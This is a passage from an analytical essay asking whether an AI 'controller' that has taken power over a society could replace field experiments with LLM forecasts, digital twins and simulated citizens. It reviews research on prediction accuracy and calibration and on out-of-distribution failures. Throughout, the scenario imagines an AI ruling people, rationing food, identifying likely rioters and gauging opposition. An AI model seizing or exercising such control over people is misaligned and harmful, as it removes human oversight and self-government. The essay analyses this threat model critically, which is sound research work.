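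Researchers often validate a simulation by checking whether its effect is within a set margin of the human effect. Shao and colleagues used a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, and counted a match only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects lay within that margin. GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects, but always predicting zero would have matched 42 of those 58.

Small effects make this test too easy. Predicting zero passes whenever

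|b| + 1.645 × SE < 0.20

where b is the effect that the human trial found and SE is its standard error. Suppose a trial finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.04. The left side is about 0.12, so zero passes. A confident forecast of −0.05 would pass as well, since it misses by 0.10 and the left side becomes about 0.17, even though it gets the direction wrong. A simulation that ignored the treatments altogether and produced only random noise as large as GPT-4's would match about 61 of the effects on average, slightly more than GPT-4 did.

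The other 16 matches are still good evidence of skill. They come from the 84 comparisons that a prediction of zero fails to match, either because the trial found a large effect or because it measured the effect too imprecisely to place it near zero. A forecast can match one of these only if it is closer to the trial's estimate than zero is, which means it has the right sign and is less than twice the estimated size. Random forecasts would match about 1.6 of the 84 on average, so GPT-4 matched ten times as many. GPT-4's forecasts were also too large, which hid some of its skill, and shrinking them raised the number of these matches to 22.

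A controller could not correct its simulations by halving every effect, because a simulated effect can already be too small. Shao and colleagues also ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, through a published experiment that told Americans that 79% of them think people should try to fight global warming. The model simulated the answers of about 4,000 real participants, using what each had said before seeing the message. The message moved real participants' beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations, but simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065. Sonnet recognised the experiment in all 20 attempts, so recognising a study does not guarantee an accurate forecast of its effects.

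The same researchers simulated discussions in which groups of five had to pool 30 facts, with or without an AI facilitator. In the human experiment, groups with the facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts. Sonnet's simulated groups mentioned 27.2 facts without the facilitator, so they could gain at most 2.8, and they gained about 1.0. Another model, Mistral, predicted that groups would mention fewer facts with the facilitator. Realistic simulated answers therefore do not guarantee an accurate estimate of a treatment's effect, because the effect also depends on how people behave without the treatment.

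### Errors that repetition does not reveal

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested only predictions of the direction of effects, but it used trials closer to those a controller would want to replace. It took 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each one, a model had to choose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Most of the papers came out before the model's training data ended, so that data may have contained some of the answers, but the model did at least as well on papers from 2024.

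The model answered each question twenty times. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Asking again would therefore not have exposed most of its errors. A controller that treated consistency as a sign of accuracy would be most misled about that 18%.

Chen and colleagues' statistics give little support to their suggestion that the model struggles with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. For GPT-4o with its best prompt, topic and tone together explain less than 2% of the variation in accuracy, an amount that could be due to chance. Vivalt's ranges are more useful as a warning, because they tend to be wider where errors are larger.

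### Forecasts without human subjects

People may be hard to forecast because they are complicated and researchers see little of their lives. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) removed that difficulty in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* by asking models to forecast experiments on software. AI models proposed 288 changes to small machine-learning programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds or estimating taxi fares. Separate runs of the models then received the complete code, its current score and the exact change, and predicted the new score. After the researchers excluded failed runs and unusable predictions, 269 changes remained.

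The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an R² of 0.49, meaning that a straight line fitted to its predictions accounts for about half of the variation in the results. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.38. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of 82% of the changes, and Astra 76%. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, so its average is weak evidence of how well it would do on a new kind of problem.

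Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When a change moved the score by 2 units, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But any imperfect forecaster will seem to underestimate results picked for being extreme, since some of them were extreme by luck. A user of the forecasts starts from the prediction, so the relevant slope is that of actual change against predicted change, which is R² divided by the published slope of 0.61, or about 0.8. A predicted gain of 1 unit therefore went with an actual gain of about 0.8, so for this purpose the forecasts were slightly too extreme.

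These results are a reason not to expect too much from a world model. The forecasters could read all of the program's code, though not all of its data, and their predictions still left half of the variation unexplained. Some of that is noise, because the researchers ran each change only once. Much of the rest may be due to the forecasters' limited computation, since a computer can find the new score by running the program for a few minutes. A superintelligence might predict the result far better, and it could also run the program. It cannot do the same with a society unless it has a simulator that it already has reason to trust.

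The forecasts are still useful for choosing between options. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues calculate that Opus 5.5's top-ranked change would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best available change. A controller with a hundred possible ration schemes could use such forecasts to discard most of them and run trials only on the remaining few.

### From ordinary trials to a controlled society

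Most of the economics trials tested familiar treatments on familiar outcomes. AI tutors are new, but researchers have measured tutoring's effect on test scores for decades. Forecasting such a trial is like applying a result from Los Angeles to New York, except that the model does it without a causal diagram. The range of places is more impressive than the range of treatments. Vivalt's papers cover schools in India, newspaper readers in Brazil and people in wartime Ukraine, and a model that forecasts well across such different societies might also forecast well in another unusual one.

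However, researchers can test only some of the things that governments do. They need money, ethical approval and willing participants, so they don't run trials of permanent curfews or abolishing elections. A controller would most want to forecast the effects of such actions, and success in forecasting experiments with job seekers and tutors is weak evidence that it could.

The trials also took place in societies that no AI controlled. The participants never saw the forecasts and no official acted on them, so the forecasts could not affect the results, whereas a controller's forecasts could. Like the tests of the BART and Mexican forecasts, these trials left the government in place, so they cannot show whether Lucas's objection applies to the AI models.

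We know how accurate the forecasts were, and how much to correct GPT-4's inflated effects, only because researchers ran the trials. Shao and colleagues calculate that confirming a simulated effect matches the real one to within 0.10 standard deviations takes a human trial with more than about 540 people in each group. A new controller would start with today's scores, but those measure forecasts about people it had not governed.

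Defenders of the replacement claim can answer that a controller only has to forecast well enough to make good decisions, even if a large trial would be more accurate. Whether a trial is worth running depends on what is at stake. Vivalt recommends concentrating research where the forecasts are most uncertain and the answer could change a policy. A controller that followed this advice would still run some trials, but perhaps far fewer than people do now.

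A more informative test would sort new trials by how much they differ from the models' training data. If the typical error stayed near 0.12 standard deviations even for the trials that differ most, the case for replacing field experiments would be much stronger. If the error grew as large as the effects, Astra's good average would mostly reflect the similarity of the trials economists run.

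## What simulated people can and cannot stand in for

A controller could run a trial on simulated people instead of forecasting the result from the trial's description. A simulated person is a language model that researchers prompt or train to answer as a given person or type of person would. Simulated people matter most for actions that nobody has tried. To replace field experiments on those actions, they would have to respond as real people would, not just sound human.

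### How researchers build simulated people

The cheapest way to simulate a person is to describe them in a prompt. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) gives the example of a married 37-year-old engineer in Tennessee with one child. The model answers as this man when asked whether he owns or rents his home.

A digital twin uses far more information about one real person. In one project, researchers interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) instead used a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The model reads all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters, before it answers a new question as that person.

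Researchers can also train the model further on participants' answers from past experiments. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocSci210, a dataset built for this purpose with 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments.

Investors have put a lot of money into these methods, which is evidence of demand but not of accuracy. Peng and colleagues report that Simile, a startup based on the interview project, has raised $100 million, and they cite press reports of a $1 billion headline valuation for Aaru, another startup in the field.

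*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes what is, by number of profiles, the largest attempt to simulate people, a system for testing products on simulated users. It has 8.3 billion profiles, about one for every person alive, each with up to 1,290 attributes such as age, English proficiency and tolerance for risk. The profiles don't correspond to the world's actual inhabitants, since a program generated most of them from statistics about how attributes go together. The researchers ran only 18,189 trials, on eight tasks. In a separate check, the simulated users behaved as their profiles specified in 366 of 400 trials, so a model told to act thrifty usually does. The check doesn't show that thrifty people would react to a price rise as the model does.

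### Answers, individuals and effects

A simulation can match real people's answers, particular individuals, or the effect of an intervention, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. Suppose support for the controller averages 50 on a 100-point scale among people without rations and 54 among people with them. A simulation that puts both groups at 52 misses each average by only 2 points but shows no effect from rations. Another puts the groups at 60 and 64. It misses both averages by 10 points, but because the error is the same in each group, it cancels in the subtraction and the simulation gets the 4-point effect right.

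Small errors do the most harm when they differ between the groups being compared. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. A regression using those labels gave an estimate that was off by about 30%, and intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 40% of the time.

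To know who would riot, a controller would need to predict how individuals behave. Peng and colleagues invited people from the 500-question dataset to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article, and put the same questions to their twins. They registered the studies and outcomes in advance. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the answer scale. The correlation measures how well the twins predict which people give higher answers than others.

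| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question alone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlation of 0.197 means the twins account for about 4% of the differences between people. Giving the twins hundreds of a person's answers, rather than only demographics, made them better at ranking people but hardly more accurate. The twins' answers also varied less than the real participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues liken to the error from surveying about ten real people.

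The interview project reported much better results. Its twins predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later. Adjusting for people's own consistency is fair, because inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict their answers. But if most people answer most questions alike, a twin can score well without capturing much about the individual. The project's correlations have a similar problem, because the researchers calculated them across questions for each person. If nearly everyone agrees with one statement and disagrees with another, any sensible guess will correlate well across the two. Peng and colleagues calculated their correlations across people for each question, which is what a controller would need to identify likely rioters.

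Newer models did not help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation, 0.232, still came from a version of GPT-4.1. Stronger models have come out since, so this is weak evidence of a permanent limit. But it suggests that the correlation was limited partly by what can be learned from 500 answers about how a person will respond to something new.

Some of the twins' errors would matter especially to a controller. The twins were more trusting than the people they simulated and more accepting of algorithms that make hiring decisions. They were also more accurate for people with moderate political views than for people with strong ones. A controller that polled such twins about life under an AI could underestimate the opposition, and its results would be least accurate for the people most likely to organise it. The twins also showed a strong default effect,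 the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. This is probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether realism is a good guide to effects. It used a trial that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to a control group or to one of 11 exercises about climate change, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations. Three language models predicted each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and effort on a task rewarded with planted trees, all on 100-point scales. Li and Ji compared the models with two simple regressions, which had the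 advantage of learning from the human answers.

| | Average error on a person's answer | Average error on an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |
| Ratio of the averages | 1.07 | 2.10 |

The models predicted answers nearly as well as the regressions did, but their errors on effects were twice as large, which a check of the answers alone would have missed. The true gap may be wider, because much of the regressions' error could be noise in the human trial. Li and Ji measured effects country by country, with an average of about 80 people per group. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would put a country's measured effect about three points from the true one on average.

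Choosing the prompt that best matched people's answers usually made the predicted treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji first tested several prompts on the control group alone, as a researcher would have to do before running a trial. The prompt with the smallest errors showed the model how six similar people from the same country had answered. On the whole sample, this prompt increased the error in predicted effects for eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, even though the six examples came from people in the same group of the trial. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of effort on the tree-planting task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which asked the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their actions, improved predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations. But its results in predicting answers were mixed, so a researcher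 choosing prompts by that measure would have had no reason to prefer it.

Li and Ji suggest that the models infer people's actions from their beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and effort on the tree-planting task was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations and 0.75 with the prompt about values. This can't be the whole explanation, since the prompt that produced the strongest correlation also gave the best estimates of effects. But it is a plausible source of error for a controller, which would need to predict riots and work more than opinions. When Li and Ji rewrote the climate messages to argue the opposite case, the simulated attitudes generally shifted in the expected direction, but the simulated actions followed no consistent pattern.

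The three models were small, cheap versions that were already old in 2026, and Li and Ji did not train them on human behaviour. Two further trials, in 12 and 27 countries, also failed to show a consistent link between realism and accurate predictions of effects, but both were about climate change as well. GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, forecast the effects in Vivalt's economics papers well when asked for them directly, so better models may make smaller errors on effects than these three did. Even then, a close match to people's answers under the current policy would still be weak evidence about how they would respond to a different one.

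Simulations can also find effects that don't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a test on 156 published studies in which language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where human participants had shown none. If both figures applied to the same model, a positive result would be almost no evidence that an action worked. This is partly because any difference becomes significant with enough simulated people.

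### What training on past experiments adds

Training models on real experiments is a natural remedy, and it clearly improves their answers. Kolluri and colleagues measured how far a model's predicted answers would have to move along the response scale to match the human distribution. After training on the experiments in SocSci210, a fairly small open model came 26% closer to that distribution on studies it had never seen, and did 13% better than the much larger GPT-4o. When the training data included some of a study's treatments, predictions for its other treatments improved by 71%.

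The larger gain came when the new treatment was closest to treatments already in the data, as we would expect with old trials generally. Both percentages measure how well the model matches answers within each group of an experiment. Given Li and Ji's results, we can't assume that its estimates of treatment effects improved by the same amount. Some improvement in those estimates is still more plausible here than with a better prompt, because the model has at least been given data on how different treatments changed people's answers.

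*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), by statisticians at the music company Spotify, explains why it matters whether the training data include different treatments. A company that trains a model on ordinary logs of its users will get more lifelike simulated users. But if the logs contain no record of different treatments, nothing in the training pushes the model toward the right effects. A controller that trained simulated citizens on the records of its fixed ration rule would have the same problem.

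### When a simulated effect equals the real one

Persson and colleagues work out when a trial on simulated people gives the right answer for real ones. They borrow from medicine, where researchers who can't wait years for deaths often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure. Here the simulated outcome is the surrogate. It doesn't have to equal the real outcome, because researchers can convert one into the other using a calibration function

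μ(x, s) = the average real outcome among people with characteristics x and simulated outcome s

which they estimate from people for whom they have both. The real effect is then the average of μ over simulated people who get the treatment, minus its average over simulated people who don't. Two conditions make this correct.

The first condition, surrogacy, is that once you know a person's characteristics and simulated outcome, knowing whether they got the treatment tells you nothing more about their real outcome. The simulation must therefore capture everything the treatment does that affects the real outcome. The other condition, comparability, is that simulated and real outcomes have the same relationship where researchers use it as where they measured it. The simulated outcomes must also fall within the range for which researchers have real ones.

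In the ration example, suppose a simulation gives tense districts an unrest of 12 without rations and 10 with them, an effect of −2. In old trials, real unrest was twice the simulated figure minus 12, so the calibrated figures are 12 and 8, which gives the true effect of −4. The controller then simulates cash payments, which nobody has tried, and gets 11, which calibration turns into 10, an effect of −2. But if families use some of the money to support a strike and the simulation leaves this out, real unrest might be 13. Surrogacy would then fail, because the real unrest that corresponds to a simulated 11 would depend on what people received. Comparability would fail if people reacted differently to the new ruler, as Lucas would expect. If real unrest now equalled the simulated figure, rations would lower it by 2 points, but the old calibration would still predict a drop of 4.

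Persson and colleagues tried the method on old tests by the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. Phrasing a headline as a question lowered the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's raw predictions gave the right sign but only 39% of the effect. Calibration with flexible statistical methods raised this to 62–68%. Persson and colleagues conclude that calibration closes the gap, since chance could explain the remaining difference, but the estimates were still about a third too small. The calibration also used real people's clicks from thousands of headline tests.

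Researchers can check surrogacy by testing whether the calibrated predictions are right on average within each group of a trial. This check requires real outcomes from people who got the treatment, so it can show that surrogacy failed for an old treatment but not that it will hold for a new one. Similarly, Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be confident that a model's errors didn't change the estimate of an effect would already know enough to do without the model.

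A superintelligent controller might build simulations that satisfy these conditions for almost every action, but it would need real people's reactions to find out whether they do. If a simulation had correctly predicted the results of hundreds of varied treatments in the record before being given those results, the controller could reasonably trust it on similar actions. It would have the least reason to trust the simulation on the actions that made simulated people attractive, because those actions resemble nothing in the record.

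### How many real people a simulation is worth

Gao and colleagues express the value of a model's predictions as an equivalent sample size, the smallest number of real observations from which an ordinary statistical program could learn to predict as accurately. They asked GPT-4 about Americans in a long-running household survey. Its predictions were worth at least 590 to 676 observations for home ownership, depending on the program, at least 41 to 59 for drinking, and at least 17 to 20 for hourly wages. For smoking, they found no evidence that its predictions were worth more than one observation. How well a model can substitute for real data therefore varies greatly with what it is predicting. The home ownership predictions would save a controller little work, because it could look up who owns a home.

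A more promising approach is to combine simulated and real people. Prediction-powered inference does this while keeping errors in the simulation from biasing the result. Suppose a controller wants the average unrest in tense districts without rations, and has real outcomes for n of them. Hullman and colleagues give the estimate as

Ȳ − λ(f̄ₙ − f̄)

where Ȳ is the average real outcome in the n districts, f̄ₙ is the average simulated outcome in the same districts, and f̄ is the average simulated outcome over a much larger number of tense districts. If the sample happens to contain districts that the simulation considers unusually restless, the second term corrects for it. The correction cannot introduce bias, because f̄ₙ and f̄ have the same expected value when the sample is random. A simulation that exaggerated all unrest by ten points would exaggerate both equally.

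The number λ sets how strongly to correct. With unlimited simulated outcomes, f̄ has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

(σ² − 2λrσs + λ²s²) / n

where σ is the standard deviation of real outcomes, s that of simulated ones, and r the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when λ = rσ/s. Substituting this gives

σ²(1 − r²) / n

so the simulation reduces the variance by the factor 1 − r². For the effect of a treatment, the controller would do this separately for the districts with and without it, using the correlation within each group.

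| Correlation r | Share of the real sample saved | Real people who give the precision of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 960 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 360 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 98 |

Peng and colleagues' twins, with a correlation of about 0.2, would save 4% of the human sample. The much higher correlations in the Nature study of GPT-4 can't be used in this formula because they are measured across the effects of different treatments, whereas r is measured across the outcomes of individual people or districts.

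Actual savings have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The combined result was, at best, as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions. If the formula above applies, the correlation was about 0.35, and unlimited predictions would have raised that equivalent to only about 11,400.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) did better in some cases by using a model's output as background information about each unit in a trial. The method keeps the estimate unbiased however bad that information is, because the prediction for each unit never depends on the group it was randomly assigned to. In a trial of whether free access to scientific papers increases citations, the best result matched the precision of a sample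 nearly 50% larger. Most of that gain came from turning the papers' abstracts into numbers that a statistical program could use. When the researchers directly asked the model which of a thousand defendants would be arrested again, it predicted that none would. Its output was useful only after they asked it to compare defendants in pairs.

The ration lottery used forty districts. With a correlation of 0.8, the controller could get roughly the same precision from about fifteen, so seven or eight tense districts would go without food instead of twenty. It would still have to assign rations by lot among those fifteen, because it needs real districts in both groups to correct the simulation, and a correlation measured under one treatment doesn't establish the correlation under another. Simulated people can therefore make a field experiment much smaller, but this method can't eliminate it.

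A controller would also have less reason than most decision-makers to skip the small trial, because its policies would affect a whole society. Persson and colleagues weigh the burden of a pilot study against the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the number of people it would affect. Suppose a wrong ration policy lowers welfare by one unit for each of ten million people, and a trial lowers it by ten units for each of 1,000 participants. The trial is worth running if it reduces the chance of the wrong decision by more than one in a thousand. Even a very good simulation would leave more doubt than that about many new policies.

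### A perfect copy of each person

Suppose every person had a perfect simulated copy that would respond to anything as the person would. The controller could run a copy once with rations and once without, and so see both potential outcomes. The objections from Li and Ji's results would disappear, because a copy that got every response right would also get every effect right. This is the strongest case for the replacement claim, and in it the controller might no longer need people as a source of information. But if the copies had experiences of their own, trials on them would arguably still be trials on people.

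The first difficulty in simulating a person is getting the right data. Two residents of a tense district might both have taken their rations and stayed quiet for ten years, though one would riot if the food stopped and the other would not. Their records are the same, so a copy built from those records could be of either person. Asking them might not help, because people often can't predict their own behaviour and may not want to tell a ruler about it. To tell them apart, the controller would need its treatment of them to have varied for reasons unrelated to how they would respond.

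A controller could instead copy the mechanism behind behaviour, by scanning a person's brain and computing what it would do. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons with many trillions of connections between them. The scan would have to capture whichever of their properties affect behaviour, and the controller would need to know how those properties work. Scientists learn this largely through laboratory experiments on living tissue, so the controller would in effect be replacing trials on society with knowledge from trials on cells. Nobody has made such a scan of a human brain, so the prior data contain none. The controller could make scans after taking power, because the replacement claim rules out new exogenous variation but allows new observations.

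Even then, copying people one at a time would not be enough, because a copy needs surroundings to respond to, and for most political questions those surroundings are other people. Whether someone joins a riot depends on whether the neighbours do, so the controller would also have to simulate the neighbours and the shops, streets and rumours that connect them. An error in this shared world could make the simulated effect wrong even if every copy were perfect.

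A perfect copy would also be hard to confirm, because people don't always respond the same way twice. In the 500-question dataset, the original twins matched 72% of people's answers, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own. People therefore matched themselves only about 82% of the time. Suppose that 80% of the variation in some outcome comes from lasting differences between people and the rest is momentary. If the controller ran a perfect copy once, the result would have a correlation of 0.8 with the real person's. Averaging many runs would raise this to the square root of 0.8, about 0.89, which by the earlier formula would save 80% of a real sample. A controller that knew its copies were perfect would need no real sample, so it would need the remaining 20% only because it couldn't be sure they were.

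A copy that was perfect on the day of the scan would become less accurate as the person went on to lose a job, make friends or hear a speech. If the controller stored the copy unchanged, it would still describe last year's person. If it ran the copy in a simulated town, the copy would live a different life. Suppose the correlation between a copy and its original starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 each year. It would be about 0.59 after five years and 0.35 after ten. The share of a real sample that the copies could replace is the square of this correlation, so it would fall from 100% to about 35% after five years and 12% after ten.

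Simulated averages could be much more accurate than simulated individuals. If a thousand people each drifted from their copies by about 5 points in unrelated directions, the average over the copies would be off by only about 0.16 points. But a famine, a war or the takeover itself would move many people in the same direction, and a shared shift of 2 points would leave the average off by 2 points however many copies the controller ran. To track such shifts, the controller would have to scan people again or feed each copy everything its original saw and heard. Either method would require observing living people for as long as the controller wanted its copies to resemble them, though it wouldn't require assigning anyone to a treatment at random.

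## Events and reactions that no record contains

The fourth premise of the replacement claim is that everything decisive is in the record and predictable. Even a controller with accurate copies of people could misjudge them if something happened that it had not thought to simulate, such as a rumour that someone had poisoned the flour. How much old data help with such an event depends on what is new about it.

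### New values, new combinations and new mechanisms

A controller may set a familiar variable to a value outside the record, for example by doubling a food ration that no earlier government had increased. Suppose half a ration lowered unrest by 2 points and a full ration lowered it by 4. Two rations would lower it by 8 if the effect keeps growing in proportion, but by only 4 if one ration already ends hunger. Both possibilities fit the record, so the controller needs to know something about hunger to choose between them.

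Familiar conditions can also occur together for the first time. Suppose rations alone lower unrest by 4 points and a curfew alone lowers it by 3. Together they lower it by 7 if their effects add up, but if the curfew stops people from collecting their food, the rations may do nothing. No record covers more than a fraction of the possible combinations. Twenty policies that are each on or off can be combined in over a million ways. There are 20 effects to learn if the effects add up, and 190 more if every pair interacts.

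Causes can also begin to produce effects through a new mechanism, one that did not operate while people were compiling the record. If neighbours begin to treat anyone who takes food as a collaborator, rations start to affect unrest through shame, and data on hunger cannot show how strong that effect is.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting allows unusually clean tests, because researchers can delete one kind of event from a model's training data and then see how the model forecasts it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI model trained on past weather. They removed every sample from 1979 to 2015 that contained a strong tropical cyclone, roughly Category 3 to 5 on the five-point scale, which cut the data by a quarter. They then tested the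 model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The model still forecast ordinary weather as well as a version trained on all the data, but it failed on the strongest storms. A cyclone's central pressure falls as it strengthens. In the tropical training data, pressure never fell below 988 hectopascals. The test storms fell below 970, but the forecasts barely got below 980. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the tropical training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. A version trained with a random quarter of the data removed did fairly well, so the failure came from the missing storms, not the smaller dataset. Nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were wrong. A controller whose records contained only small riots might likewise forecast that a large one would soon die down.

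Some versions were trained without the strong storms from only one ocean region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They predicted that region's Category 5 storms much better than versions trained without any strong tropical cyclones, though usually not as well as the model trained on everything. Their training data still covered the region and included strong storms elsewhere, so only the combination was new. The data without any strong tropical cyclones still contained storms at higher latitudes with equally low pressure, but these didn't help the model predict Category 5 storms. Sun and colleagues think this is because heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while storms at higher latitudes get their energy in another way.

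Later studies are more favourable to AI. Zhang and colleagues reported that AI models underestimate record heat, cold and wind, and do so more for bigger records. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond the record* that those models gave a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, and that even a perfect forecast of this kind falls short of extremes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees and the record is 40, the average is 39, which will be three degrees too low whenever the record is broken. They tested four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes, and these beat the leading physics-based system on heat and cold records in 2022 at almost every lead time from two to ten days. For wind, the advantage shrank as the records got bigger.

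The ranking also depends on how researchers count errors. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that a physics-based model tended to score better when they counted only record-breaking events, while AI models generally scored better when false alarms counted too. The AI models missed more extremes but raised fewer false alarms. Recalibration can correct much of this. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), AI forecasts were the most informative about extremes in most settings once the researchers had recalibrated each model in the same way.

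None of these replies repeats Sun's test, because the newer models trained on data that included strong storms. A temperature that breaks the record in one town may also be ordinary in another, so local records mostly test models on temperatures that are new to a place but not to the training data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) also found AI better on record heat, but it does not rule out limits in extrapolating beyond the training data. Even with full training data, some weakness remains in cyclone forecasts. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the best AI system located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based one, but still tended to underestimate their peak winds.

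A controller could also use a simulator to look for disasters before they happen. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their weather model, the altered storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the American coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. This is an easy way to find dangers missing from the historical record, but it finds only those the model can produce. The version of Sun's model trained without strong storms would probably never have produced a realistic Category 5 hurricane.

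### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model that has learned the mechanism behind its data should cope better with new conditions, but a model can predict accurately without having learned it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planetary orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of the force on each planet and looked for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), that doesn't involve distance.

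In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to the model's design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate labels, so the model had to learn from scratch which labels were neighbours. When they instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, what the model learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With only the last two, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost exactly, but with a hundred it encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse, which is how Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. The ellipse version was also more accurate when predicting further ahead, because noise affected it less. Training for accuracy can therefore favour a model that hasn't learned the underlying mechanism.

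The two versions would disagree if conditions changed. If a sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape, because its speed would equal the escape speed from the remaining mass. A model that continues the ellipse would predict that the planet comes round again. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the mechanism can handle such cases. But every orbit in their data had the same central mass, so even the version that encoded force could not have learned how force depends on that mass. Liu and colleagues also knew from Newton's laws that two positions were enough, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge about what to leave out of a model of unrest.

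### What a simulator's builders leave out

The journalist Timothy Lee argues that simulation cannot replace real data, because builders need the data to know what to simulate. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, written for Understanding AI before 2025, he imagines an AI that designs rockets by launching them in a simulated world. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the simulator's builders have to leave things out, and they need to know how real rockets fail to choose well. For example, fuel sloshing in its tank can push a rocket off course. Builders who know this can add it to the simulator, but they could also just design a better tank. If they don't know it, they are likely to overlook it in both the simulator and the tank design.

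Chess programs avoid this problem because they play the real game when they play against themselves. Wars are at the other extreme. An AI planning an invasion of Taiwan could not deduce soldiers' morale or the existence of secret weapons from first principles, and China could not run practice invasions to find out.

Lee's argument is weaker where a simulator rests on well-tested lower-level laws. Engineers who simulate the fuel as a fluid will see it slosh even if none of them expected it to. Someone still has to decide to model the fuel as a fluid rather than a fixed weight, but a cautious engineer with enough computing power could model every part of the rocket in similar detail. Nobody yet has lower-level laws for a society that are both well tested and practical to compute.

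Lee's main example was Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee acknowledged that its cars crashed much less often than human drivers, but they struggled with unusual traffic and with directions from police officers. The driverless service also stayed off freeways. To accurately simulate an officer directing traffic, Lee wrote, Waymo would have to simulate the officer's brain as well as the body.

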